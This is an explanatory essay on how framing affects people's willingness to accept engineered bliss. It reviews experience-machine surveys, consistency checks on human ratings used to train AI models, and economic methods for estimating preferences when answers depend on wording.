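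When a reversible version feels just as good as the permanent one, offering both could also make the reversible version look better against ordinary life. Most people would see the permanent version as clearly worse because they couldn't undo it, though a few might want it for that reason. For everyone else, the permanent version would serve as a decoy. This effect is much less certain than the drop in people choosing permanence.

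A presenter could also make permanent bliss the middle option by adding a more extreme one, such as bliss that erases all memory of a person's earlier life. If the compromise effect applies here, more people will then accept permanent bliss. Adding several extreme versions might make it look even more moderate.

**Bliss beside a worse form of bliss.** The direction of this effect is the hardest to predict. If the worse form differs only in amount, say 6 out of 10 against the main offer's 9, the attraction effect and Hsee's evaluability hypothesis both suggest that the main offer will look better. People without a firm view should be affected most, and those sure they want to keep their ordinary lives should be affected little. If the worse form differs in kind, for example because the person lies motionless and unaware of visitors, it may make all bliss seem repellent. *Factors that promote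 the repulsion effect in preferential choice* discusses this possibility as tainting, where a mouldy orange reminds people that oranges can go mouldy. If tainting is the cause, the effect should grow as the two options become more alike. But when Frederick and colleagues added a mouldy orange or a bruised apple to a choice of fruit, choice shares changed by at most one percentage point.

A worse form of bliss, which nobody would want, helps the woman only by letting her judge what the better one offers. The presenter could instead ask her to rate the best and worst weeks she remembers, then say where bliss would fall on the same scale.

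## How acceptance of bliss changes with the way it is offered

Nobody has had to accept or refuse real engineered bliss, so the nearest evidence comes from surveys about Robert Nozick's experience machine. Since 2010, researchers have varied who receives the offer, whether that person starts inside or outside the machine, what the technology is, and what happens to family and friends. The share of people who accepted ranged from 10% to 87% across these versions.

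### Nozick's two versions

Nozick first described the experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Neuropsychologists stimulate a person's brain so that she thinks and feels that she is writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floats in a tank. She can choose any experiences she likes and comes out every two years. Nozick expected people to refuse and concluded that something matters to them besides how their lives feel from the inside.

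The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes Nozick's second version of the thought experiment, from *The Examined Life* (1989). The machine now runs for the rest of the person's life, friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide it, and the person forgets connecting. In both versions other people can connect too, so nobody has to stay behind to look after others.

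Nozick used the experience machine to argue against hedonism about well-being, the theory that only pleasure and pain determine how good a life is for the person living it. If hedonism is true, someone thinking only of her own good should connect. Philosophers usually argue from the refusals in two steps. Most people refuse because contact with reality matters to them, and the best explanation for why it matters to them is that it is good for them. The first step fails if people refuse for some other reason, such as a dislike of change. Anyone studying whether people want bliss faces the same problem, since a refusal could be a response to the bliss itself or to how it was offered.

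### From 16% to 55%

Dan Weijers, a philosopher in New Zealand, tried to write an offer that excluded such other reasons. In his main experiment, reported in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), students in four first-year classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing, each read one of seven versions of the offer. Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 version, 66 (84%) chose reality and 16% accepted the offer.

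In the version that Weijers considered least biased, a stranger named Boris has just learned that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without ever noticing the switches. He must choose one of them for the rest of his life, and he will not remember choosing. The students had to ignore the effects on his family and on society, assume that the machine always works, and say what was best for Boris himself. Of the 77 who read this version, 54.5% chose the machine.

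With a sample of this size, the true figure could easily lie anywhere from about 43% to 66%, so the experiment cannot establish that a majority favours the machine. It does establish a large rise from 16%. In slides for a 2018 talk, Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, divided the rise into the contributions of three changes:

- Rewriting the offer to remove irrelevant factors, while still asking people about themselves, added 16 percentage points.
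- Asking about a stranger added 12 points.
- Saying that the stranger had already spent half his life in the machine added another 12.

These steps add up to 40 points, but the published figures differ by 38. The last step matches an earlier run of the experiment in 2011, in which 75 of 124 students (60%) chose the machine for the half-and-half stranger and 45 of 93 (48%) chose it for an ordinary one. The step sizes are therefore best treated as rough estimates. Even the 12 points from the half-and-half life are uncertain, because a one-sided test gave a 5.1% probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance.

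In the 2011 version, people in the machine also still made their own decisions, whereas in the later version they only felt as if they did. Acceptance was 60% in the 2011 version and 54.5% in the later one, a gap that could easily be due to chance in samples this small.

Weijers treats the last two steps as a measure of status quo bias. In the slides he puts its contribution at about 25 points, with question marks on both sides of the figure. However, besides evening out the starting point, the half-and-half story places nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences in the machine and nearly all of his least enjoyable ones in reality. This gives students a reason to think that reality suits Boris badly, which Nozick's offer does not. Some of the last 12 points may come from that reason and not from the change in starting point.

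### Asking people who are already connected

Reversing the offer is a more direct way to look for status quo bias. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed this general method, the reversal test, in 2006. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, the test is to ask whether it would be good to reduce it. They applied it to human intelligence. Someone who thinks that raising and lowering intelligence would both be bad has to believe that the present level is about the best one. That could be true, but it needs a reason, and someone who has none probably favours the present level because it is the present one.

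Adam Kolber had already applied the same idea to the experience machine in 1994, by asking whether people would leave a machine they were already connected to. People who refuse to enter because they value contact with reality should want to leave. If they refuse both to enter and to leave, valuing reality can't explain both answers.

Felipe De Brigard ran the experiment, publishing it in 2010. His participants, all students, had to imagine learning from a reliable source that they had spent their lives in an experience machine and could now disconnect. The versions differed in what they would find outside:

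- In one version, the student's real life was that of a prisoner in a maximum security prison. Only 3 of 24 students chose reality.
- In another, the student was really a multimillionaire artist living in Monaco. Half of the students chose to stay in the machine.
- In a third, the life outside was not at all like the life the student had known. Here 59% chose to stay.

The encyclopedia reports that 13% chose reality when De Brigard asked people to imagine they were already in the machine, but it omits that in this version their real life was in prison. Few people would leave any comfortable life for a prison cell, whatever they thought of machines. The Monaco version is better evidence that people prefer their present state, since half the students turned down a life that was both real and luxurious. With 24 students, though, the true share could be anything from about 30% to 70%.

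De Brigard and Weijers both explain these answers by status quo bias, which Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, links to loss aversion. Someone outside the machine sees her present life as what she would lose, and someone inside sees her life there the same way. Weijers also offers his own reversal, in which a philosopher at a conference learns that his life so far has been simulated. He visits reality, finds it slightly duller, and discovers that nearly all of his friends and family either are in experience machines or do not exist in reality. His father is there, but is not really the man he knows as Dad. In Weijers's experience of presenting the two stories, far more people choose the machine in this one. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion to the explanation, which is plausible because an unknown life is a gamble whether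 one is entering the machine or leaving it.

De Brigard's reversed offers do not yield an unbiased acceptance rate. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that they replace a bias in favour of reality with one in favour of the machine. De Brigard also did not put Nozick's original offer to any of his groups, so the comparison with 84% is between his students and those in another study.

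Basil Smith raised a different objection in 2011. A person who leaves De Brigard's machine loses everyone she knows, so she may stay for her friends, even if they are simulated, and not because she dislikes change. Smith surveyed a more varied group of people in two countries. When his version stressed that they would have to start their lives over if they left, 71% chose to stay, compared with 59% in De Brigard's study.

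Weijers replies that if people stay in the machine for the sake of friends who exist only there, then the reality of those friends matters less to them than Nozick supposed, and hedonism survives. This is a fair answer in the argument about hedonism, but it is less useful for working out how much of a refusal is due to framing, because attachment to particular people is a reason to stay put, not an effect of the wording. The woman who refuses bliss because of her friends would pass the reversal test if, inside the machine, she also refused to leave the friends she had there, since her reason would be the same in both cases.

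### A pill in place of a machine

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill in 2018. According to the encyclopedia, 29% of people accepted a short version of the machine, whereas 53% accepted the pill.

Part of the 24-point rise may be a framing effect, in which people accept the same happiness more readily because it comes in a less frightening form. Pills are familiar, unlike floating in a tank with electrodes in one's brain. But according to the encyclopedia, the pill is also a different option, because it changes how a person feels about the world without changing how she perceives it. She still meets her real friends and does her real work, but she gives up having feelings that fit her circumstances and might, for example, be delighted at a funeral.

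Engineered bliss is closer to the pill than to the experience machine in this respect. The woman is offered lasting, intense well-being, and nothing in the offer requires her to live among simulated people. If a presenter compared the offer to the experience machine, listeners would probably assume a loss of contact with reality that the procedure need not involve, and fewer would accept. If the presenter compared it to a pill, listeners might miss how far permanent bliss could alter what they do. Either comparison brings in facts about a different offer, and the two results suggest that the choice between them could matter a great deal.

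### Why people say no

Weijers asked the students to explain their answers, so we can see how many were answering the question he had asked. Among those who refused Nozick's machine, 34% gave reasons that contradicted the story, for instance that the machine might break down. Philosophers call this imaginative resistance. Another 10% added frightening features that the story did not contain, which Weijers calls overactive imagination. A further 9% said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing", a reasonable complaint about the 1974 version that does not apply to Nozick's later one.

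Weijers's sorting is open to dispute. He counted people who found the machine scary or unnatural as over-imagining, but according to the encyclopedia, the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing it.

Expertise in philosophy doesn't seem to protect people from the effects of how the offer is made. In 2018, Guido Löhr gave several versions of the experience machine thought experiment to philosophers and to people without philosophical training. The philosophers' answers were inconsistent from one version to the next, and only slightly more consistent than everyone else's. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others gave reasons that ignored or embellished the story.

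Some of the philosophers Löhr counted as breaking the rules gave answers like "I cannot ignore my husband and son", even though Nozick had said that everyone else could connect too. Weijers's students gave similar answers about their responsibilities to other people. These answers are errors in a test of hedonism, because hedonism is a theory about what is good for the person herself, and a duty to a child is a separate matter. But researchers asking whether people want bliss have to count them, because someone who refuses for her family's sake is still refusing the offer.

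Philosophers also disagree about whether worries over identity break the rules of the thought experiment. The machine has to erase the memory of connecting, or its users would know that their triumphs were simulated. Ben Bramble argues that this might end the person's life by replacing her consciousness with another. Christopher Belshaw argues that the machine would have to alter much of her psychology, since an ordinary person who suddenly seemed to rival Proust would otherwise find it odd. According to the encyclopedia, both are resisting the thought experiment, because the story implies that the person survives. Someone offering a real procedure can't stipulate survival and can only report what is known about it.

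Doubts about reliability fall into the same class. In Nozick's thought experiment it is correct to ignore the chance of a breakdown, because he rules it out, but Weijers grants that a person offered a real machine should demand the strongest possible evidence that it is safe. If about a third of the people who turn down an imaginary machine do so partly because they don't believe the description, some of those who turn down real bliss presumably won't believe that it is safe. They would be refusing a riskier offer than the one the presenter meant to make, and the presenter could find this out by asking for their reasons.

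### When friends and family have already gone

Weijers, at the University of Waikato, followed up Smith's point about relationships. He recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, paid them a living wage and checked that they were attentive. In the first version of his scenario, set in 2062, a person is offered a permanent place in a machine that serves only her. She would meet no real people there but would experience enhanced versions of her favourite ones. If she refuses, nobody will ask again. Of 140 people, 42% said accepting was the best thing to do for themselves.

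The second version added that all of the person's family, friends and dependents had already accepted places in their own machines, so she would have no further contact with them whether she lived inside a machine or outside. Acceptance rose to 68% of 101 people, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance.

The share of people who would stay out of the machine fell from 58% to 32% when reality no longer included their existing relationships. This supports the claim that people refuse the machine in good part because they don't want to leave other people. Weijers concludes that losing these relationships makes reality about half as valuable, but the shares can't support that. They measure how many people prefer one life to the other, and a small change in value could lead many people near the point of indifference to switch.

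The change may also have worked as advice. If everyone a person trusts has accepted, she can reasonably infer that they thought it was a good idea, just as people infer a recommendation from a default. The experiment can't separate the effect of that inference from the effect of loneliness. Both effects would arise if an AI system offered bliss. As their friends accepted, people who had refused early would find the life they had chosen to keep getting emptier, and acceptance could rise without anyone coming to like bliss more.

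Weijers also looked for differences between people. In the first version, people were more likely to accept if they were more interested in virtual reality or had felt depressed more often in the past week, and more likely to decline if they scored higher on a questionnaire about flourishing. He warns that he tested many variables without correcting for it, so some of these links may be due to chance, and most of them disappeared in the second version. The link with depression is plausible, since people who feel bad have more to gain. If it is real, the acceptance rate would depend on who is asked and on which day.

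### Two lives with the same amount of pleasure

In most of these experiments, the machine offers more pleasure than reality does. Rowland argues that a person may therefore choose it even if she believes that contact with reality is good for her, because she thinks the extra pleasure outweighs it. Rowland calls this view Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism and finds support for it in De Brigard's results. The students seem to have traded pleasure off against reality, since 87% preferred the machine to prison but only 50% preferred it to Monaco.

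Rowland therefore rewrote Boris's story so that his real life and his life in the machine were equally happy. Half of his most enjoyable experiences had taken place in each, the machine was safe, and he had to make an active choice because he would die if he chose neither. Of 81 people on Mechanical Turk, 73 said that Boris should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

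The encyclopedia identifies a serious fault in the design. People could pick the machine or reality, but they could not say that the two lives were equally good, which is the answer hedonism requires. Rowland replies in a footnote that only one of the 73 who chose reality wrote that the choice made no difference, that most explained that reality matters in itself, and that truly indifferent people should have split about evenly between the boxes. The last point is the strongest, because the actual split was 73 to 8. It isn't decisive, because Rowland asked everyone for a written explanation, and a person with no view may pick the answer that is easier to defend. A third box for indifference would have been better, but it would probably not have reversed the result.

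Rowland's 90% is good evidence that people put some weight on reality, but it doesn't show how much. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, describe a "freebie problem" in comparisons where two cases are identical except that one includes an extra good, so choosing it requires no sacrifice. Someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should still choose the real life for Boris, because it is just as pleasant and she might be wrong. She would give the same answer as a person who would sacrifice half her happiness to stay in touch with reality. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer add that people may prefer the real life in such comparisons because it contributes something to the world, which makes it morally better without making it better for the person living it.

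### The acceptance rates together

The table counts choosing to stay in the machine as acceptance. Where the sources give no sample size, there is a dash.

| Experiment | What people chose about | Starting point | People | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers (2014) | Nozick's 1974 machine, for oneself | Reality | 79 students | 16% |
| Weijers (2014) | A more pleasant life, for a stranger | Half and half | 77 students | 54.5% |
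| Weijers's 2011 run | A more pleasant life, for a stranger | Reality | 93 students | 48% |
| Weijers's 2011 run | A more pleasant life, for a stranger | Half and half | 124 students | 60% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Machine or prison | Machine | 24 students | 87% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Machine or wealth in Monaco | Machine | 24 students | 50% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Machine or a very different life | Machine | — | 59% |
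| Smith (2011) | Machine or starting life anew | Machine | — | 71% |
| Hindriks and Douven (2018) | A short version of the machine | Reality | — | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven (2018) | An experience pill | Reality | — | 53% |
| Rowland | Equally pleasant lives, for a stranger | Half and half | 81 online | 10% |
| Weijers (2018) | A personal machine, for oneself | Reality | 140 online | 42% |
| Weijers (2018) | The same, with family and friends already in machines | Reality | 101 online | 68% |

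Most of the spread from 10% to 87% reflects differences in the scenarios, so it is not evidence that people have no preference about bliss until somebody words the question. Prison, Monaco, equal pleasure and the disappearance of one's family are facts that should affect what a person prefers, not frames, and it is sensible to change one's answer when they change. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, reports that hedonists use the varied results to deny that there is a widespread intuition against the machine. The same variation also fits a population that cares about pleasure, reality and other people at once.

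The starting point is the clearest candidate for a framing effect. The best estimate of its size is 12 percentage points, the difference between responses about an ordinary stranger and about one who has lived half his life in each place. This is much smaller than the 71-point gap between the 16% who would enter Nozick's machine and the 87% who would stay in De Brigard's, but a 12-point difference can still turn a minority into a majority, as it did in the 2011 run.

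Acceptance rates for roughly the same offer also differ between studies. When offered a machine for themselves, starting from reality, 16% of Weijers's students accepted, compared with 29% of Hindriks and Douven's participants and 42% of Weijers's American online workers. The descriptions, participants and years all differed, so it is unclear which difference was responsible. The 84% refusal rate comes from one class exercise in 2012, so it doesn't establish how people in general respond to the machine. The encyclopedia suggests that the majority for reality might not last as virtual reality becomes more familiar, and the link Weijers found between people's choices and their interest in the technology weakly supports this.

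Several of the rates also measure something narrower than whether people want the machine. Weijers and Rowland asked what was best for the person alone, leaving out family, friends and society. Someone could answer that the machine would be best for her and still not want it, because she wants other things besides her own good. The 42%, 54.5% and 68% don't separate people like her from those who also want the machine.

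Finally, everyone in the table was answering a questionnaire, and Smith objected that imagining a choice is different from facing it. The encyclopedia defends the method by arguing that people are likely to be calmer and more rational on paper, and that the experiments were never meant to predict real choices. That defence works for philosophers who want careful judgments about well-being, but Smith's objection still holds for anyone who has a real offer to make.

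## Testing for a preference and estimating it when answers conflict

Each person in the experience machine surveys answered once, so nobody can tell which of those who accepted would have refused a differently worded offer. A presenter who can talk to the woman more than once can check her answer by asking again later, rewording the question, changing the order of the options, and asking related questions. When each person answers only once, economists can still infer something about the group's preferences.

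### Four checks on an answer

Survey researchers have long checked answers by asking again later. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their earlier answers. Many apparently answered without having an opinion, perhaps to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

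The presenter should wait at least a week before asking again, because in the job-choice experiments by Simon and colleagues, much of the extra attraction of the chosen job had faded by then. If the interval is too short, the woman may remember her first answer and repeat it to be consistent. After several years, her children may have left home, and a different answer could come from a real change in what she wants.

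A reworded question has to contain the same facts as the original. For example, the presenter could tell the person once that she would keep all her memories and another time that she would lose none of them. To test whether order affects her choice, the presenter could mention ordinary life first on one occasion and bliss first on another. If she picks whichever comes first, she may be satisficing, which means taking the first option that seems good enough instead of looking for the best.

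Related questions can show whether her answers are consistent. If she refuses because her children need her, she should be more willing to consider an offer that starts after they have grown up. If she refuses that too, her children may not be the reason, or not the only one.

The presenter learns more when someone fails these checks than when she passes them. If she says yes to one wording and no to another, her answer depends on the wording. If she says no to both, she may have a settled preference, or she may have recognised the question and repeated her answer. Ghafouri and colleagues add that genuine preferences should predict what people do, but nobody can check that for bliss until someone accepts it.

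### What the checks found in ratings of AI

Ghafouri and colleagues applied these ideas to the human ratings that developers use to train language models. They sort responses into four types by how much each reveals about the rater's values. The examples in the table come from PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for AI replies, and show one person's scores for the same reply on different occasions.

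| Type of response | What lies behind it | Example of conflicting scores | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only a need to complete the task | 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly reply to "Hello" | Discard it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
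| Measurement artifact | A fault in the task or a careless reading | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the question | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not fully settled | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | Use it for training |

They found 44 cases in PRISM in which a person had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. Non-attitudes therefore make up 57% of these inconsistent cases, not 57% of all ratings. The classification relies on judgment about the content. Conflicting scores for a greeting count as non-attitudes because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about, while conflicting scores for a contested question usually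 count as constructed preferences. By that standard, a woman who wavered about bliss would be constructing a preference, since the offer raises many things she cares about.

To test whether rewording a request changes how people rate it, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning in different words, and in 281 cases one person had rated both requests in a pair. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases, 16 to 30 points apart in 12.5%, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another request for much the same thing.

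Three pairs are a small sample for estimating a general rate, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged for themselves which requests were equivalent. The two reactor requests differ slightly, because one asks for a rapid increase in reactivity and the other for maximum power. That could explain a gap of a few points, but hardly a gap of 100. In a small follow-up survey with minimal wording changes, about 13% of raters gave inconsistent scores.

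The more consistent half of the raters also rated requests about 13 points more harmful, on average, than the other half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of requests. A developer who treats all raters alike would therefore train a model on noticeably more permissive judgments.

The consistent raters were not necessarily right. Someone who gives almost every request a score near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the link between consistency and harsher ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce better models. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer has to test people's answers to find out who is inconsistent.

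### Objections to the checks

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that better noise models, such as those that give each rater a separate error rate, can handle some inconsistent ratings. A person who picks one reply over another in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and it may be reasonable to train on it. But they argue that a single noise model treats an answer with no preference behind it the same as an answer that is informative under one wording. A model cannot easily separate these cases if each person answers only once, which is a good reason to collect repeated answers.

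Averaging across many raters helps if people err in both directions equally often, but not if one group errs mostly in one direction, as the permissive ratings suggest. This weakens another possible objection, that inconsistencies average out and current methods work well enough. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that they don't know how common the problem is in other datasets or how much it affects finished models. Most datasets contain no repeated questions, so researchers cannot look for it there.

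Inattention is a simpler explanation for some of the conflicting scores, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks and rated clear cases consistently, and that the inconsistencies varied with wording and content. Some developers may also object to the burden of asking everything twice, but they could repeat a small sample of questions. This objection is even weaker for permanent bliss, because asking the woman four questions instead of one is a tiny burden compared with the harm of a permanent mistake.

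Finally, human ratings may matter less as developers train models on tasks with checkable answers. Ghafouri and colleagues leave this possibility open but point out that safety training and personalization still rely on human judgment. Assessing an offer of bliss would rely on it entirely, since no calculation can verify whether somebody wants to accept.

The checks also miss differences in how people interpret a question. Two raters may agree that a reply should be "helpful" and each answer consistently, even though one takes the word to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting. Similarly, the woman might refuse bliss every time because she imagines lying sedated in a bed. The presenter would learn this only by asking her what she thinks she is refusing.

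### Estimating preferences when each person answers once

Sometimes a presenter can't ask people twice, and asking twice can change the answers. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what can be learned from a group when each person has answered under only one of two frames. In their example, 40% of a company's customers let it use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. Customers are free to decide under both rules, but the opt-in result suggests that most want privacy and the opt-out result that most don't mind sharing.

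Their method estimates the preferences of consistent choosers, people who would make the same choice under both frames. It depends on four assumptions:

- **Frame separability.** A person's preference does not depend on the frame. If people choose ice cream in summer and hot chocolate in winter, the season is not a frame, because it changes what they want.
- **Frame exogeneity.** The frame a person gets is unrelated to how she would choose. Assigning frames at random guarantees this.
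- **The consistency principle.** Anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option.
- **Frame monotonicity.** The frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction. In the privacy example, nobody would share their data under an opt-in rule but withhold it under an opt-out rule.

Together, these assumptions leave three kinds of customer, who always share, never share, or follow the default. Let Y(0) be the acceptance rate under the less favourable frame, here opt-in, and Y(1) the rate under the more favourable one, here opt-out. Under opt-in, only the customers who always share will accept, so Y(0) is their share of the population. Under opt-out, only the customers who never share will refuse, so their share is 1 − Y(1). All the consistent choosers together make up Y(0) + 1 − Y(1). The share of consistent choosers who prefer to accept is therefore:

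Y(0) ÷ (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1))

In the privacy example, 40% of customers always share, 35% never do, and 25% follow the default. The consistent choosers are 75% of customers, and 53% of them (0.40 ÷ 0.75) prefer to share. The company can calculate this without knowing which of the customers who shared under opt-out are consistent.

A company might instead average the two rates, which gives 52.5% here. The average is close to the 53% only because the consistent choosers are almost evenly divided. Averaging counts each person who follows the default as half a yes, which pulls the result towards 50%. In Goldin and Reck's example, voters in a referendum respond to the wording of the question. If officials randomly assigned each of two wordings to half the voters, the result would move towards an even split, which could defeat a proposal that needs a large majority.

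Monotonicity may fail. Suppose 10% of customers resist whatever the company seems to want, sharing under opt-in and refusing under opt-out. Then only 30% always share and 25% never do, so 0.30 ÷ 0.55, or about 55%, of consistent choosers prefer to share. The formula still gives 53%, because it counts the contrary customers as consistent sharers under opt-in and as consistent refusers under opt-out. Contrary customers always pull the formula's answer towards 50%. Without monotonicity, the privacy data show only that at least 53% of consistent choosers prefer to share.

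### The people who follow the frame

Customers who choose consistently may have different preferences from the 25% who follow the default. If nobody knows what that 25% prefer, the proportion of all customers who prefer to share could be anywhere from 40%, if none of them do, to 65%, if all of them do. Any narrower estimate needs an assumption about how a person's preference is related to how easily the frame affects her.

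People with strong preferences may be more willing to reject a default. If those who dislike sharing their data feel strongly and those who don't mind feel only mildly, more of the first group will be consistent, and the 53% will be too low for customers as a whole. If sensitivity to defaults depends only on habits or education unrelated to privacy, the 53% will apply to everyone.

Goldin and Reck tested their method on 9,887 employees of a large American company that changed its retirement savings plan from opt-in to opt-out in 1998. Under opt-in, 49.1% enrolled. Under opt-out, 85.9% enrolled and 14.1% did not. The formula gives 0.491 ÷ (0.491 + 0.141), so 77.7% of consistent choosers preferred to enroll. The table shows what the same data imply for all employees under different assumptions.

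| Assumption | Employees who prefer to enroll |
|---|---|
| The first three assumptions, without monotonicity | 35% to 100% |
| All four assumptions | 49% to 86% |
| All four, and people who follow the default want to enroll no more often than consistent choosers | 49% to 78% |
| All four, and people reject the default only if they gain enough by it | 69% |
| All four, and employees of the same pay, age, sex and race have the same preferences whether or not they follow the default | 75% |
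| All four, and people who follow the default have the same preferences as consistent choosers | 78% |

Goldin and Reck doubt the last assumption because groups with more consistent choosers also had more people who wanted to enroll. Employees in the highest pay band were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those in the lowest, and their consistent choosers were about 40 points more likely to prefer enrolling than consistent choosers in the lowest band.

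Goldin and Reck also compared their estimates with what employees did later. The employer's contributions belonged fully to employees only after two years, so people who expected to leave early had less reason to enroll. Groups with a lower estimated preference for enrolling did have more members who left within two years. This suggests the method detected something real about what employees wanted, but no comparable evidence exists for preferences about bliss.

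A company could learn more about the people who follow the default by making some of them less sensitive to it, for example with a simpler form. Suppose that with the simpler form, 45% of customers allow data use under opt-in and 50% under opt-out. Then 45% share under either default and 50% share under neither, so consistent choosers have risen from 75% to 95% of customers. The 20% who became consistent are made up of 5% who share and 15% who don't, so a quarter of them prefer to share, far below the 53% among customers who were consistent from the start.

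This works only if the simpler form changes how people choose without changing what they want. A presenter offering engineered bliss might give some people a quiet month to decide and others ten minutes. If people form their preference while answering, the month could change both that preference and the effect of the wording, and the calculation would not separate the two.

Goldin and Reck point out that their method removes only the effect of the frame they studied. If another bias affects people under both frames, the method will count their consistent mistakes as preferences. For example, if someone refuses bliss under every wording because she dislikes any change, the method records a preference for ordinary life. If people who follow the frame have no preference at all, as some psychologists would say, there is nothing to estimate for them, and the only meaningful result is the share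 of consistent choosers who prefer each option.

### What the formula gives for bliss

The experiments in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* can illustrate the calculation. In them, 16% of participants accepted Nozick's original machine, and about 55% chose the machine in the version written to be least biased. If these were two frames for one offer, and the other assumptions held, 16% of people would always accept, 45% would always refuse, and 39% would switch. Of the 61% who chose consistently, 26% (0.16 ÷ 0.61) would want the machine. Among everyone, the share could be anywhere from 16% to 55%.

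These data break or strain all four assumptions. The most serious problem is separability. One version asked students what they would do themselves, and the other asked what was best for a stranger, ignoring the effects on his family. A student could consistently answer no to the first question and yes to the second. The stranger's happier past in the machine was also a fact about him rather than a frame.

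Goldin and Reck designed the method for people who answer once, so it can be used with separate samples. But the two groups have to be alike, and groups of fewer than 80 students can differ by chance. Sampling error alone gives the 26% a range of about 16% to 37%.

Monotonicity could also fail, because some people might take a risk for themselves that they wouldn't recommend to a stranger. They would accept the version about themselves but refuse the one about a stranger. The formula would then overstate the share of consistent choosers who want the machine, because that share is below 50% and contrary choosers pull the estimate upwards. The consistency principle is also doubtful, since about a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that contradicted the story. If they disbelieved the other version too, they would count as consistent choosers who prefer reality, although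 they had never considered the offer as written.

The estimate depends on which two versions the analyst treats as the same offer, and it moves from a clear minority to a small majority when the two versions differ less. In Weijers's 2011 run, 48% chose the machine for an ordinary stranger and 60% chose it for a stranger who had spent half his life in the machine and half outside it. Treating the starting point as the frame gives 0.48 ÷ (0.48 + 0.40), or 55% of consistent choosers in favour of the machine, and a range of 48% to 60% for everyone. This pair is closer to what the method requires, although it still measures what people think is best for a stranger.

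### Counting only choices that never conflict

Goldin and Reck estimate what a population prefers, but whoever makes the offer also has to decide what to do for each person. Under the cautious rule that Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, one option counts as better than another for a person only if she never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the frame. If her choices conflict, neither option ranks above the other.

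If the woman refuses bliss under every wording, default and order, ordinary life is better for her by this rule. If the neighbour accepts whenever bliss is the default and refuses whenever it isn't, the rule doesn't rank the two lives for him. Bernheim and Rangel recommend accepting this ambiguity rather than guessing at a hidden true preference.

The rule can't rank options in a circle. Suppose it ranked ordinary life above bliss, bliss above a mild form of bliss, and the mild form above ordinary life. If the person were offered all three, she couldn't choose bliss, because ordinary life would be available and she never chooses bliss when it is. For the same reason, she couldn't choose the mild form while bliss was available, or ordinary life while the mild form was. But she has to choose something, so the circle is impossible. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other rule settles more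 comparisons without sometimes overruling a choice the person has made.

The rule can still be applied when an anchor changes how much someone would give up for bliss. Suppose the woman would give up at most four years of ordinary life for one year of bliss after hearing a low number first, and at most ten years after hearing a high one. Under either anchor, she would give up three years but not twelve, so the rule decides those cases. Between four and ten years, her answer depends on the anchor, and the rule does not decide. A smaller gap between the two limits leaves fewer cases undecided, and with no gap the rule gives the same results as ordinary economic theory.

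The rule's weakness is the word "never". Small chances of a mistaken yes add up over many frames, as they do over repeated offers, and one is enough for the rule to treat a person's preference as unclear. Testing more frames can only reduce the number of clear cases, and a persistent presenter could probably find some description of bliss that almost anybody would accept once.

To deal with this, Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to exclude some choices, such as those made when the frame confuses or manipulates the person, provided the analyst states the reason openly. A yes to an offer that didn't mention the bliss was permanent would be a good candidate for exclusion. Goldin and Reck raise a different objection, that the rule requires knowing how each person would choose under several frames, which observers rarely see, and provides no information about the people whose choices change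 with the frame.

Goldin and Reck's four assumptions imply only that some unknown share of the 39% who would switch in the bliss illustration would be better off with bliss, if they have a preference. This is also not enough to determine what any of them should do.

### When answers can't reveal the best frame

A presenter who wants to use the best nudge must first identify the frame that leads each person to what she really wants. Benkert and Netzer (2015), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, ask whether an observer could identify that frame from a person's choices, even after seeing her choose under every available frame. They find that it depends on how she makes decisions.

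Suppose the woman is offered four options, which she truly prefers in this order: reversible bliss, her ordinary life, a mild permanent lift in mood, and permanent intense bliss. She regards the first two as good enough and takes whichever of them the presenter mentions first. Repeating the test with the options in every order will show that she likes both better than the other two, but not which of the two she likes more, because the order of presentation decides that choice every time. The presenter therefore can't tell which order of presentation is best for her, and collecting more answers would not help.

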